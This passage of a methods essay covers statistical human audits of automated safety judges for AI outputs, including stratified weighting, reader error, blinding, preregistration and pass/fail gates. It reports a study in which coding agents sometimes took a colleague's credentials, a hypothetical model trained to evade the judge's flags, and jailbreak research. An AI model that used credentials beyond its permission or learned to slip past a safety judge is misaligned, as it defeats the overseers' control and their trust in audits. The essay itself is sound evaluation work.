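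A correction of this kind usually multiplies the chance of selection by the share of selected cases that people completed. In the invented audit, that is 1/16 × 588/600 = 0.06125, and its inverse is 16.3, the same weight as before. Correcting for the completion rate is therefore the same calculation here as dropping the missing labels, and it relies on the same assumption. The assumption is more believable if evaluators apply it within smaller groups, such as long outputs if readers tend to give up on those. With only 12 outputs still unlabeled, though, it makes more sense to send them to a specialist.

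Even with a complete set of labels, the weighted estimate from that audit could be wrong because of how the chunks were sampled. Cao and colleagues drew two groups of 150 chunks from pools of known size, but they don't explain how they chose the 70 videos that supply the other 490. If they picked videos to cover every type of harm, weighting those 490 chunks by the size of their group would not make them representative.

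### Three mistakes look like three misses

The three misses in the example could all be human errors. If readers mislabel 0.5% of safe outputs as unsafe, they will report about three misses in a sample of 600 safe outputs. Weighting then adds about 48 nonexistent unsafe outputs to the estimate. Reading more outputs wouldn't help, because reading all 9,600 would still produce about 48 false alarms. In the flagged stratum, the same error rate would add less than one output to the count.

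Readers can also overlook unsafe outputs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* treats human error the same way as a judge's error, so the Rogan–Gladen correction applies, with the readers' sensitivity and false-alarm rate instead of the judge's. In the example, readers called 0.5% of the sampled unflagged outputs unsafe, and the corrected number of misses depends entirely on those two rates.

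| Readers' false-alarm rate | If they catch every unsafe output | If they catch 70% | If they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 69 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 55 | 77 |
| 0.25% | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one imperfect label per output and no information about the readers' accuracy, we generally can't tell from the data which of these figures is right. Measuring the false-alarm rate well enough also takes many labels. By the rule of three, readers would have to label about 3,000 outputs known to be safe, without one false alarm, to show that their rate is below 0.1%.

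Having an expert re-read only the three reported misses takes much less work, but the estimate can then only go down, because the check can remove false alarms but can't find unsafe outputs among the 597 that readers called safe. *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposes having an authoritative assessor check a sample of the original assessments and estimating the error rates from that sample. In the invented audit, the expert could re-read all three misses and a random 100 of the 597. This adds a third phase of sampling, so each unsafe output the expert found among the 100 would count 5.97 × 16, or about 96 times, and would raise the estimated unsafe rate by almost a percentage point.

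### Why readers overlook rare harm

When positive cases are rare, people answer "negative" more readily, so they tend to miss a larger share of the positives and raise fewer false alarms. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect with pictures of white blood cells, some of which were *blasts*, a cancerous type. Its results show that false alarms decrease when positives are rare, although its introduction says they increase. In one condition of an earlier experiment that the paper reanalysed, 10% of the pictures showed blasts, and students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, as does a majority vote over repeated answers from a judge that is usually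 wrong.

They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical data. A third of the pictures users labelled had known answers, and the app gave users feedback on those. Among the rest, 20% showed blasts. The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. For two groups, 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, and for the other two, 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

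With 20% feedback, individual users overlooked about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other pictures. With balanced feedback, they overlooked fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, even though the share of blasts in the unlabelled stream was the same. In the 20% condition, combining nine yes-or-no answers still left 28% of blasts overlooked. The best result in that condition came from recalibrating the probabilities against the pictures with known answers, first for each user and then for the average of nine users. About 9% of blasts were then overlooked, with false alarms at about 3%. Recalibrating only the individual answers increased the share of blasts that individuals overlooked to nearly 60%.

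We shouldn't apply these percentages directly to a safety audit, because the users were judging pictures, not reading text under a detailed rubric, and blasts were forty times as common as misses are in the invented unflagged stratum. But an effect of this size would matter. If readers overlooked 40% of the unsafe outputs in the unflagged sample and raised no false alarms, the three they found would represent five in the sample, and the estimate would be 80 misses instead of 48.

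The effect may also reverse for vague categories. In some experiments, people who judged whether faces were threatening or whether proposed studies were unethical applied the label more readily as clear cases became rare. "Unsafe" is arguably closer to "unethical" than to "blast", so evaluators can't assume that their readers err only by overlooking harm.

The field experiment suggests that evaluators could take a simple precaution and shuffle all 1,000 outputs together before readers see them. Nearly one in four will then be unsafe, whereas readers who receive the unflagged outputs as a separate pile will find about one unsafe output in 200. The benefit is a guess, because Epping and colleagues varied the feedback and not the mix of outputs. Shuffling may also lead to more false alarms, each with a weight of 16. But an expert can quickly re-read the few reported misses, while nobody knows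 which of the 597 "safe" outputs need another look.

Readers should also see the outputs in random order. Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. If readers finished the flagged outputs first, this drift would mainly affect their labels for the unflagged ones, where each overlooked harmful output affects the estimate most.

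### Blinding and second readers

Shuffling also helps hide the judge's verdict. A reader who knows the verdict and trusts it will confirm some false flags and pass some misses, so some of the judge's errors end up in the labels meant to correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people review AI suggestions, found that people who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much and accepted wrong ones. Financial incentives had no consistent effect on performance. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which audited an automated survey of prediction models, the reviewer saw the source text, the variable name and the relevant legal passages, but not the AI's labels or reasons.

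Other information can bias readers too. In the LinkedIn audit, the relationship between pay and a human reader's remote-work labels was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden. The study calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive. Blinding can also remove too much. In the same study, deleting every sentence that mentioned pay removed the evidence of remote work from 6% to 12% of postings. In a safety audit, evaluators should hide the judge's score and the model's name from readers but show them the whole output and its prompt.

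A second reader should label the same outputs without seeing the first reader's verdicts. A third person, usually more experienced, then settles the disagreements, which is called *adjudication*. If each reader wrongly flags 0.5% of safe outputs and their errors are independent, both will flag the same safe output only once in 40,000 cases, so the adjudicator can correct nearly every false alarm. Overlooked harm is harder to catch this way. Under the same assumption, if each reader catches 60% of the unsafe outputs, both will miss 16% of them, and the adjudicator will never see those. The true figure is probably higher, because an ambiguous rubric or the rarity of harm can mislead both readers in the same way.

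### Kappa from an enriched sample

Evaluators often report *Cohen's kappa* as proof that the labels are reliable. Kappa is the agreement between two readers beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most they could achieve:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how common unsafe outputs are, so the same readers will have different kappas in different samples. This applies, for example, to two readers who each catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 0.5% of safe ones, with independent errors.

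| Outputs that both readers label | Share unsafe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's 1,000 outputs, unweighted | 24.3% | 0.85 |
| The whole population | 2.88% | 0.75 |
| The unflagged outputs | 0.5% | 0.42 |

Among the unflagged outputs, the readers would agree 98.9% of the time, yet about half of each reader's "unsafe" verdicts would be false alarms. Evaluators could not tell this from a kappa of 0.85 in the audit sample, because most of the unsafe outputs in that sample come from the flagged stratum. They can estimate kappa for the population by giving each pair of labels its usual weight of 1 or 16, but the result will depend on very few misses. They should also publish the two readers' labels for each stratum, so others can see how often the readers disagreed about the reported misses.

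Error rates from an enriched sample need the same care. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, which language models had first labelled. Two reviewers, blind to those labels, independently checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks, deliberately oversampling those labelled inconsistent. They changed two labels, or 2.2% of the sample. Both changes came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. Weighting gives an estimated error rate of (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels in all. According to the study, this figure leaves out any errors by the reviewers.

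### If "unsafe" has no single true label

A label can be wrong only if the output has a correct label, and a critic could argue that many outputs don't. Competent people who understand the rubric may still disagree about whether a vague description of lock-picking gives useful help to a burglar. Beck's studies also found that annotations depend on who makes them and how the task is set up. If some outputs have no correct label, then part of what looks like label error is a difference of opinion.

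This objection is right about many borderline outputs, but it doesn't apply when a reader skipped the last paragraph. The unsafe rate is also still meaningful, because it describes the verdicts that a particular group of readers would reach with a particular rubric and way of settling disagreements. Two models' rates are comparable only if all three are the same.

The rule for resolving disagreements between readers can change the estimate considerably. Suppose 480 of the unflagged outputs are borderline, one reader in ten would call each of them unsafe, and everyone agrees the other unflagged outputs are safe. If one randomly chosen reader labels each sampled output, the audit will find three misses on average, and the weighted estimate will be 288 unsafe outputs. If a large panel labels each output by majority vote, the audit will find no misses, and the estimate will be 240. Both procedures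 are legitimate, but using single readers measures how often a typical reader would object, while using a panel measures how often most readers would.

Cao and colleagues handled the disagreement by analysing their "arguable" labels both ways. When they counted arguable chunks as harmful, the judge's precision was 96.1% and its recall 82.8%. When they counted them as safe, precision fell to 81.4% and recall rose to 87.1%. The judge flagged 38.1% of the chunks in the main test. If the audit represents those chunks, about 44% of them were harmful when arguable chunks count as harmful, and about 36% when they count as safe.

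## When does a human audit count as a formal endpoint?

In the hypothetical audit, the estimated unsafe rate is 2.88%, but this doesn't settle whether to release the model, because the developer never wrote down a limit or what would happen to a model that exceeded it. Someone who wants to release the model can call 2.88% low, and someone who wants to delay it can reply that the interval reaches 3.8%. Without a limit and a consequence set in advance, the audit is a supplementary check, however carefully the evaluators drew and labelled the sample.

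An audit is a formal endpoint only if a different result would have led to a different decision, under a rule set before anyone saw the labels. The decision can be about whether to release a model, whether researchers make a claim, or whether they may use a particular judge.

### Measuring the model, qualifying the judge, or describing

Evaluators can use the same human labels in three ways. They can measure the model's outcome directly, as in the invented example. They can qualify the judge, using the human labels to decide whether the judge is good enough and then using the judge's labels to decide the result. Or they can describe how people labeled some of the outputs.

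*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a human audit to decide whether an automated judge was accurate enough to use. The study tested whether models trained on the same data fail on the same *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers gave thousands of prompts to 150 small models and collected 20 responses per prompt from each model. These were too many to read, so the judge, WildGuard, labelled which responses were refusals. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,200 responses from 15 models. WildGuard's labels had to match theirs on at least 85% of responses overall and at least 75% for every model. If agreement fell below 75% for any model, a new judge would relabel every response before the researchers reported any results.

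WildGuard passed only because the results were weighted, with 88.0% accuracy overall and 78.2% on its worst model. The researchers had filled 40% of the sample with responses on which WildGuard and a second judge disagreed. Without weights, WildGuard's accuracy was 75.8% overall and below 75% on six models. The first version of the rule used unweighted accuracy, but the researchers rightly changed it before any labels existed because their sample contained so many disagreements. If they had changed it after seeing the 75.8%, the calculation would have been just as correct, but nobody could know whether they would still have changed the rule if WildGuard had passed without weights.

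This audit was a formal endpoint for the judge, but it did not decide anything about the 150 models. Although WildGuard passed, it overcounted failures in a later audit of responses to two sets of jailbreak prompts. It labeled 54.9% of the responses as failures to refuse, while people labeled 29.7% that way. Chang and colleagues could accept this because their main result compares which prompts defeat each model, and correcting for WildGuard's false alarms barely changed that result. Someone who wanted to know how often the models fail could not have used WildGuard's rate.

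An accuracy threshold is almost useless for qualifying a judge when harm is rare. In the invented example, a program that never flagged anything would match the human labels on about 97% of outputs and easily clear both thresholds that WildGuard had to meet. For rare harm, the thresholds should apply to the judge's recall and false-positive rate.

Chang and colleagues had also predicted that WildGuard would reach an accuracy of at least 90% and a kappa of at least 0.8. It missed both, with a kappa of only 0.52, but the researchers kept using it because they had set no consequence for missing the predictions. The predictions were therefore not endpoints, even though they were recorded in advance.

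The human labels in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* only described a sample, because the primary outcome, refusal, kept the automatic labels regardless of what the human reviewers found. This made little difference, since the main judge and the final human verdict differed on refusal in only 3 of the 185 responses.

The main results of *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) also came from automatic judges. An automated auditor continued 100 real coding sessions with each of three models in three scenarios, 900 runs in all, to test whether the models would overstep their instructions. In one scenario, the model's own login fails and a colleague's credentials are in a nearby file. The judge classified 1 to 6 of every 100 runs as cases where the model took the credentials.

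Lim and Neo checked the judges of the models' behaviour by hand. A check like this formally qualifies a judge only if somebody has decided in advance how many errors would disqualify it. The sample also has to be large when the behaviour is rare. If 3% of runs contain the behaviour, a random sample of 20 runs will contain no examples about half the time, and the checker will then learn nothing about how often the judge misses it.

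### An audit that could have overturned a claim

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit with almost the same design as the invented example, although it concerns databases and not safety. The paper studies systems that turn an English question into a query in SQL, a standard database language. The benchmark supplies a reference query for every question, and a system's answer counts as wrong if its results differ from the reference query's. Some of the reference queries are faulty. For example, one searches for a student named "timmothy" in lower case, but the database stores "Timmothy", so the query finds nobody.

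An AI reviewer examined answers that the benchmark had rejected and flagged 73 of the 508 questions as having a suspect reference query. Two database engineers then checked all 73. They also checked two random samples of 40 questions, one from the 130 that the AI had examined but not flagged, and one from the 305 that it had not examined because the benchmark had rejected no answers to them.

| Group of questions | Questions | Human labels | Weight | Judged defective | Estimated defective |
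|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 3.25 | 8 | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 7.6 | 3 | 23 |
| All | 508 | 153 | | 51 | 89 |

Liu and colleagues set a rule before the engineers labelled anything. The flags would count as supported if the share of defective queries was at least 40% among the flagged questions and at least 25 percentage points higher there than among the examined but unflagged ones. If the difference was under 10 points, the researchers would withdraw their claim that the AI had found defective reference queries. Anything else would count as partial support. The shares were 54.8% and 20.0%, a difference of 34.8 points, so the flags counted as supported.

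Weighting the same labels gives an estimate of 89 defective queries in the whole benchmark of 508, or 17.5% (95% interval 12.2% to 22.8%). The unweighted share is 33.3% (51 out of 153). Liu and colleagues calculated the weighted estimate afterwards, and no decision depended on it. The audit was therefore a formal endpoint for the flags but provided only a descriptive estimate for the benchmark. The endpoint did not need the weights, because it compared two shares that each came from a single stratum.

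Calculating the 17.5% late did little harm, because the draw was random and the weights followed from the design, which left the researchers few choices. They had more freedom with the verdicts that the engineers had marked as borderline, because the plan did not specify whether to include them in the main comparison. Including them gives the difference of 34.8 points, while two ways of excluding them give 44.0 and 60.2. All three exceed the required 25 points. If the rule had required 40, the researchers could have changed the result by choosing how to treat the borderline verdicts.

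### The conditions

These eight conditions are a synthesis of sampling theory and recent practice, not an official standard.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts define the outcome | The judge's errors determine the result | Unbiasedness |
| Evaluators fix the population and the quantity | Somebody drops awkward prompts or switches to a more flattering measure | Credibility |
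| Every output has a known, nonzero chance of a human label | Some misses can never enter the sample, or enter it with the wrong weight | Unbiasedness |
| Evaluators freeze the flags and the draw | Somebody redraws until a sample looks good | Unbiasedness and credibility |
| The limit, the analysis and the consequence are in writing before anyone sees the labels | Somebody picks the rule that gives the preferred result | Control of decision errors, and credibility |
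| Readers work blind, and a preset procedure settles their disagreements | Readers copy the judge, or an interested person picks the final labels | Unbiasedness and credibility |
| A rule covers missing labels | Hard cases vanish from the result | Control of decision errors, and credibility |
| The sample is large enough to decide | A model passes or fails by luck | Control of decision errors |

An audit can meet the conditions for unbiasedness and still fail as a formal endpoint. The invented audit fails because it sets no limit and no consequence, even if its estimate is good. A developer could also publish a detailed plan and follow it exactly, but read so few outputs that the result depends mostly on chance.

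### Protecting the estimate

Freezing the draw is part of giving every output a known chance of selection. If the population contains 48 misses, an evaluator who labels three separate samples of 600 and reports only the one with the fewest misses has about a 47% chance of reporting one miss or none, compared with 19% for a single sample. Each draw was random, but the weight of 16 is wrong for a sample chosen for its result. To prevent this, evaluators can save the list of outputs, the judge's flags and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) before anyone reads an output. Other people can then repeat the draw and check that they get the same sample.

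Blinding sometimes requires hiding more than the judge's verdict. In Liu and colleagues' audit, the engineers saw each question, the database structure and the reference query, but no system's answers. The AI had never examined 305 of the questions, so these had no rejected answers, and showing rejected answers for the others would have revealed which group each question came from. But the engineers knew the hypothesis, and their instructions included examples of the kinds of fault the AI had already reported.

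A preset procedure for disagreements matters because the person who settles them can have an interest in the result. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors labelled responses and settled their disagreements together. One of them had registered the study's predictions. In one set of 1,200 responses, they disagreed on 332. In 214 of those cases, the final label matched the one given by the author who had registered the predictions, and in 102 it matched the other author's. They did not know which model had produced a response or how WildGuard had labelled it, but they knew whose label was whose.

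The simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis with each reader's own labels. Chang and colleagues did this for their main finding, that two models built from the same *pretraining run* (the long first stage of training) fail on more similar sets of jailbreaks than two models built from separate runs on the same data. The gap in correlation between the two kinds of pair was 0.156 with the final labels, 0.144 with those of the author who had registered the predictions and 0.124 with those of the other author. All three 95% intervals exclude zero, so the finding doesn't depend on who settled the disagreements.

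In Liu and colleagues' audit, the project lead settled the engineers' 13 disagreements. The difference is 36.2 points with one engineer's labels alone and 27.7 points with the other's, and both meet the rule. Liu and colleagues also calculated that the difference would have been at least 20.2 points however the 13 cases were resolved. A difference of 20.2 points would have counted as partial support, so even a reader who doesn't trust the project lead's decisions can rule out a worse verdict.

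The rule for missing labels needs to be set in advance, because otherwise somebody who has already seen the result can choose how to treat them. In the earlier example, readers could not judge 12 outputs. Counting these as unsafe raises the invented model's rate from 2.88% to 4.80%, so with a limit of 3%, this choice determines whether the model passes. Counting missing labels as unsafe stops a developer from passing a model by leaving the hardest outputs unlabelled.

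### Enough labels to reach a decision

The 185 human labels in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* were far too few to serve as an endpoint for its main comparisons, which were between versions of the same harmful request with different parts translated. The largest difference was in the model Mistral Small 4, which refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the opening instruction was in Spanish than when the harmful part was. The audit covered only five or six responses for each version and model, so changing one label would move the refusal rate in one of these groups by 17 to 20 points. The audit was still large enough to check the judge's overall agreement with people.

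A rule can also set a threshold for each of many small groups when the sample is too small to show whether each group meets it. Chang and colleagues required 75% accuracy on each of 15 models, with about 80 labels per model. Every estimate was above 75%, but the 95% interval extended below 75% for six models. For two models, changing the label with the largest weight would have brought the estimate under 75%, and the researchers would have had to relabel everything with a new judge.

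Liu and colleagues' rule for the reference queries also did not account for sampling error. Suppose 39 of the 130 examined but unflagged questions had defective queries. The true difference would then have been slightly under 25 points, but about 7% of random samples of 40 of these questions would contain eight or fewer defective queries. Given the observed difference of 34.8 points, partial support is less likely to be true, but it remains possible.

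In another audit by Liu and colleagues, two other SQL experts labelled 1,028 answers from two systems to test whether a new confidence score predicted correct answers better than an existing one. Before finalizing the sample, Liu and colleagues calculated that it could detect a difference in AUC of about 4.5 points. Under their decision rule, the improvement counted as real if it was statistically significant for both systems, an artefact if it was significant for neither, and mixed otherwise. The improvement was 7.0 points for one system and 1.5 for the other, so the verdict was mixed. The smaller result was still informative because its interval ended at 4.3 points, which excluded the 8.3-point improvement estimated from automatic labels.

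*Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* compared ways of training a small model on the outputs of larger ones. The researcher could claim that the new method produced better-supported answers only if people found more answers supported by the evidence and less unsupported material. Good automatic scores could not make up for a failure on these points. The claim also had other requirements, so human labels could block it but not establish it on their own.

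The automatic scores improved, with accuracy rising from 46.8% to 63.4%. But people found adequate support in none of 20 answers from the new method and in 1 of 20 from the old one. They found unsupported material in all 20 of the new answers and 19 of the old ones. The study therefore does not claim an improvement. It also does not claim that the new method is worse, because finding no supported answers in 20 is compatible with a true rate of supported answers as high as 14%. Twenty labels were enough to withhold the claim of improvement because the rule required the researcher to show one.

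### Writing the rule down first

*Preregistration* means recording the question, the analysis and the decision rule before the results can influence them. It is needed because an audit usually allows several reasonable analyses. In the invented example, a developer could compare a limit of 3% with the estimate of 2.88%, with the upper confidence limit of 3.8%, or with the 4.80% that results from counting unjudged outputs as unsafe. Only the first comparison passes the model. Someone who sees the labels before choosing can always find an argument for the comparison that gives the preferred answer, perhaps without noticing the motive. (How to choose between the estimate and the upper limit is a separate statistical question.)

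In a two-phase audit, the evaluators should fix the limit before running the judge. Waiting until afterward may be too late, even if no one has seen the human labels, because a developer may be able to estimate the result from the number of flags. Suppose earlier audits have shown that people confirm about 60% of the judge's flags. A developer who sees 400 flags then expects about 240 confirmed unsafe outputs, or 2.4% of the population, before anyone has read the flagged outputs, and could easily propose a limit of 3% instead of 2%.

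The audit in the distillation study shows why the timing of a change needs checking case by case. The original plan called for 20 positive outputs (ones that gave an answer or a definite verdict) and 20 cautious ones from each training method. After opening the predictions and summarizing the automatic results, the researcher found that one method had produced only 14 cautious outputs and changed the plan to use however many were available. No human labelling had begun, but the automatic results could already have suggested which changes would help. The change was probably harmless, because the study used the cautious outputs only to measure how well the annotators agreed. Readers can see that only because the paper says what changed and when.

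It also matters who can check the record. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* listed its six main comparisons in the experiment's configuration file before data collection, and it acknowledges that this was an internal record, not a third-party registration. Liu and colleagues recorded a hash of the file behind one of their label sheets before any labels existed. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anybody edits the file. But their preregistration documents and the engineers' labels are not public, so outsiders cannot verify what the rule was.

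That may be acceptable for a research paper, but a developer that makes money if its model passes should have to give the plan to someone else before the audit starts, or publish it with a date the developer cannot change. The plan can be short, but it needs to identify the outputs, the rubric, the sample, the limit and what happens if the model exceeds that limit.

A preregistered endpoint can still be a poor one. A developer could preregister accuracy as the endpoint for a program that never flags anything, follow the plan exactly, report 97% and learn nothing about safety. Preregistration also allows improvements made before anyone sees the labels, such as Chang and colleagues' switch to weighted accuracy.

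### Findings that nobody planned for

Strict rules can let a developer dismiss a serious finding. Suppose a reader in the invented audit comes across working instructions for a nerve agent in an output outside the sample. The written rule compares the weighted unsafe rate with 3%, and the rate is 2.88%. The developer could say that the model passed and that the nerve agent output, being unplanned, is a supplementary finding with no effect on the decision.

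That would be a misuse of the rule. A single confirmed output proves that the model can produce such instructions, regardless of how the output was sampled or when the plan was written. To clear the model, evaluators need to know something about the thousands of outputs that nobody read, and they can learn that only from the planned sample, not from any single safe output. An unplanned finding can therefore justify stopping a release, but not clearing a model.

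In a less dramatic example from Liu and colleagues, two of the systems studied decline to answer when they are unsure, under a statistical procedure meant to ensure that at most 10% of questions receive a wrong answer. The experts' labels put the share of wrong answers at 20.0% for the first system and 17.2% for the second. This finding was unplanned, because the preregistered rule for those labels concerned only the confidence score. Across nine ways of handling unclear verdicts and disagreements, the experts' figure exceeded the system's reported rate by 9 to 12 percentage points for the first system and 6 to 8 for the second. Anyone relying on the 10% limit should stop, even though no preregistered rule covers the result.

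A critic could answer that this makes it too easy to stop a model, because people who search through enough subgroups will always find one that looks bad. Suppose the 600 unflagged outputs, with their three misses, were divided equally among 20 languages. Each language would have 30 labels, so a single miss would give it a miss rate of 3.3%, more than six times the overall rate of 0.5%. At least one language would have to look this bad, even if the model were equally safe in all of them.

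The critic is right that such a result is weak evidence about the language. It justifies delaying the release for a second audit, with fresh outputs in that language and a limit fixed in advance. The nerve agent instructions are different because the concern is the output itself, not an estimated rate. In that case, the developer needs a second reader, who doesn't know the first reader's verdict, to confirm that the instructions would work.

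The same standard has to apply when an unplanned finding favors the model. Suppose the model's rate of unsafe outputs exceeds the limit, and the developer then notices that most of those outputs came from one unusual prompt template. Excluding the template would bring the rate below the limit, and there may be good reasons to do so, but the developer looked for them only because the model had failed. The developer can change the population for the next audit and draw a new sample, but the failure stands until the model passes that audit.

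Developers can also plan for some unexpected findings. They could write a rule that any confirmed output with working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction stops the release, no matter who finds it or where. The nerve agent output would then stop the release, and nobody would have to argue about whether an unplanned finding counts.

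## How does a weighted audit decide pass or fail?

Suppose the developer in the invented example had set a limit of 3.5% before the audit, so the model must have fewer than 350 unsafe outputs among its 10,000 to pass. The weighted estimate is 288, or 2.88%. Passing every model with an estimate below the limit would pass far too many unsafe models. For example, a model with exactly 350 unsafe outputs, of which the judge flagged 240 and missed 110, should fail. But its estimate falls below 350 whenever the sample of 600 contains six misses or fewer, which happens in 46% of samples.

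### Presuming that the model is unsafe

A *hypothesis test* avoids this by rejecting a starting assumption, the *null hypothesis*, only if the data would be surprising under it. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's failure rate is at or above the limit and certify the model only if the test rejects that assumption. In a weighted audit, evaluators can do this by calculating a one-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate and passing the model only if the bound is below the limit.

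Three misses among 600 labels are compatible with up to 121 misses among the 9,600 unflagged outputs, according to the hypergeometric calculation. Adding the 240 confirmed flags gives an upper bound of 361 unsafe outputs, or 3.61%, so the model does not pass. (The earlier figure of 3.8% was the upper end of a two-sided interval.) If the model had exactly 350 unsafe outputs, about 8% of samples would contain three misses or fewer, which is more than the 5% the test allows.

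A gate can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is passing a model whose unsafe rate is at or above the limit, and a *false fail* is failing a model whose rate is below it. These are Type I and Type II errors, respectively, when the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. The test keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% or less for any sample size, provided the sampling and the labels are sound. The chance of a false fail depends on how many outputs people read.

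The developer might prefer the opposite presumption, under which a model passes unless the audit proves that it exceeds the limit. With 600 labels, that proof would require at least 12 misses in the sample, so a model with a true rate of 4.0% would pass about 70% of the time. Reading fewer outputs would make passing easier, and a developer who read no unflagged outputs would always pass this model. If the model is presumed unsafe, reading fewer outputs makes passing harder, and with fewer than about 260 unflagged labels the invented model could not pass even if people found no misses.

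### Pass, fail and undecided

A gate can have a third result, undecided, because failing to prove that a model is below the limit doesn't prove that it is above it. The model fails only if a one-sided 95% lower bound is at or above the limit. If the lower bound is below the limit but the upper bound isn't, the result is undecided.

| Misses among the 600 | Estimated unsafe rate | Result at a limit of 3.5% |
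|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2.40% to 2.72% | Pass |
| 3 to 11 | 2.88% to 4.16% | Undecided |
| 12 or more | 4.32% or more | Fail |

The result for the invented model is undecided, as it often will be with so small an audit. If the model's true rate is 2.88%, it has about a 42% chance of passing and almost no chance of failing, which leaves about a 58% chance of an undecided result.

The developer therefore has to decide in advance what happens to an undecided model. If it can be released, the developer is applying the lenient presumption, and the model with a true rate of 4.0% is released 70% of the time. If undecided models are never released, the developer withholds most models as safe as the invented one. The sensible choice is to delay the release and read more outputs under a plan written before the first labels are collected. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control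 in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar rule for false statements. It certifies when the upper bound is at or below the limit, rejects when the lower bound is above it, and otherwise keeps sampling.

Feng and colleagues use only two results, so they withhold every undecided model as well as the failed ones. This is just as strict about false passes, but a developer can't tell which models failed and should be retrained, and which are undecided and may only need a larger audit.

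### How many labels a gate needs

The *power* of a gate is the chance that it passes a model that really is below the limit. Suppose that 0.5% of the unflagged outputs (48) are misses and people confirm 240 flags, as before.

| Unflagged outputs read | Most misses that still allow a pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 62% |
| 1,400 | 9 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 97% |

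For 1,400 labels, the simpler Poisson approximation gives 83%. The original audit therefore had less than half the labels it needed for a reasonable chance of passing a model this safe. Evaluators could have guessed the miss rate and done the same calculation to find this out before anyone read an output.

The required sample grows quickly as the model's unsafe rate approaches the limit. With 1,400 labels, a model with 330 unsafe outputs would pass only about 14% of the time, although its 3.3% rate is below the 3.5% limit. If the limit were 3.0%, people would have to read roughly 7,000 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs to give the invented model an 80% chance of passing. The developer might then do better to read all the outputs or make the model safer.

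The calculation also depends on the number of confirmed flags. If there were 300 instead of 240, only 50 misses would bring the model to the limit, and it could hardly pass unless people read nearly everything. Because the flagged count has no sampling error, evaluators can safely read all the flagged outputs first and then set the size of the unflagged sample with a formula they wrote down earlier. But readers will then see the unflagged outputs as a separate pile, where harm is very rare and easy to overlook.

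### Comparing two models

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a new version, model B, is safer than the original, model A. Each model produces 10,000 outputs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and unsafe | 240 | 120 |
| Unflagged outputs | 9,600 | 9,800 |
| Misses among 600 unflagged labels | 3 | 6 |
| Weight of each miss | 16 | 16.3 |
| Estimated misses | 48 | 98 |
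| Estimated unsafe outputs | 288 | 218 |

The weighted estimate of harm falls by only about a quarter from model A to model B, while the count based on flagged outputs alone halves, from 240 to 120. The two differ because model B's sample contained twice as many unsafe outputs that the judge had missed. The judge caught an estimated 83% of model A's unsafe outputs but only 55% of model B's. This drop could occur if the developer trained model B to avoid the judge's flags and it learned to be harmful in ways the judge doesn't detect.

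Even the smaller fall is uncertain. The two samples are independent, so their variances (about 716 for model A and 1,488 for model B) add, giving the difference of 70 a standard error of about 47. The 95% interval runs from −22 to 162, so model B could be slightly worse than model A. This is a Wald interval based on nine misses, and combining the exact limits for each model gives a wider one, from about −50 to 180. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 70, people would have to read about 1,800 unflagged outputs from each model.

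Running each model through the gate does not show which is safer either. At a limit of 3.5%, model B passes, with an upper bound of about 3.1%, and model A is undecided, but the interval for the difference between them contains zero. The different results show only that model B has met the standard of proof and model A has not. Having fewer confirmed flags, which add no sampling error, helped model B pass.

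A comparison also needs a rule for differences too small to matter. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) set a tolerance and classify each update as an improvement, a decline or a negligible change. They study accuracy, but the same method would work for safety. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise, and the mean score is the change in accuracy. Prompts that get the same final answer from both versions score 0 and need no human label. With a tolerance of 50 outputs, the change from model A to model B could be an improvement or negligible, so the evaluators would need more labels. Zhou and colleagues collect labels one at a time until they can decide.

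### Looking more than once

Evaluators who stop when the result looks decisive can't use an ordinary test at every check. Suppose they check the invented audit after 600, 1,000 and 1,400 unflagged labels and pass the model the first time it meets the condition in the power table. A model with exactly 350 unsafe outputs has about a 2% to 3% chance of passing at each check, but a 5.8% chance of passing at one of the three. This is only slightly above 5% because there are only three checks and misses come in whole numbers, which keeps the chance at each check well below 5%.

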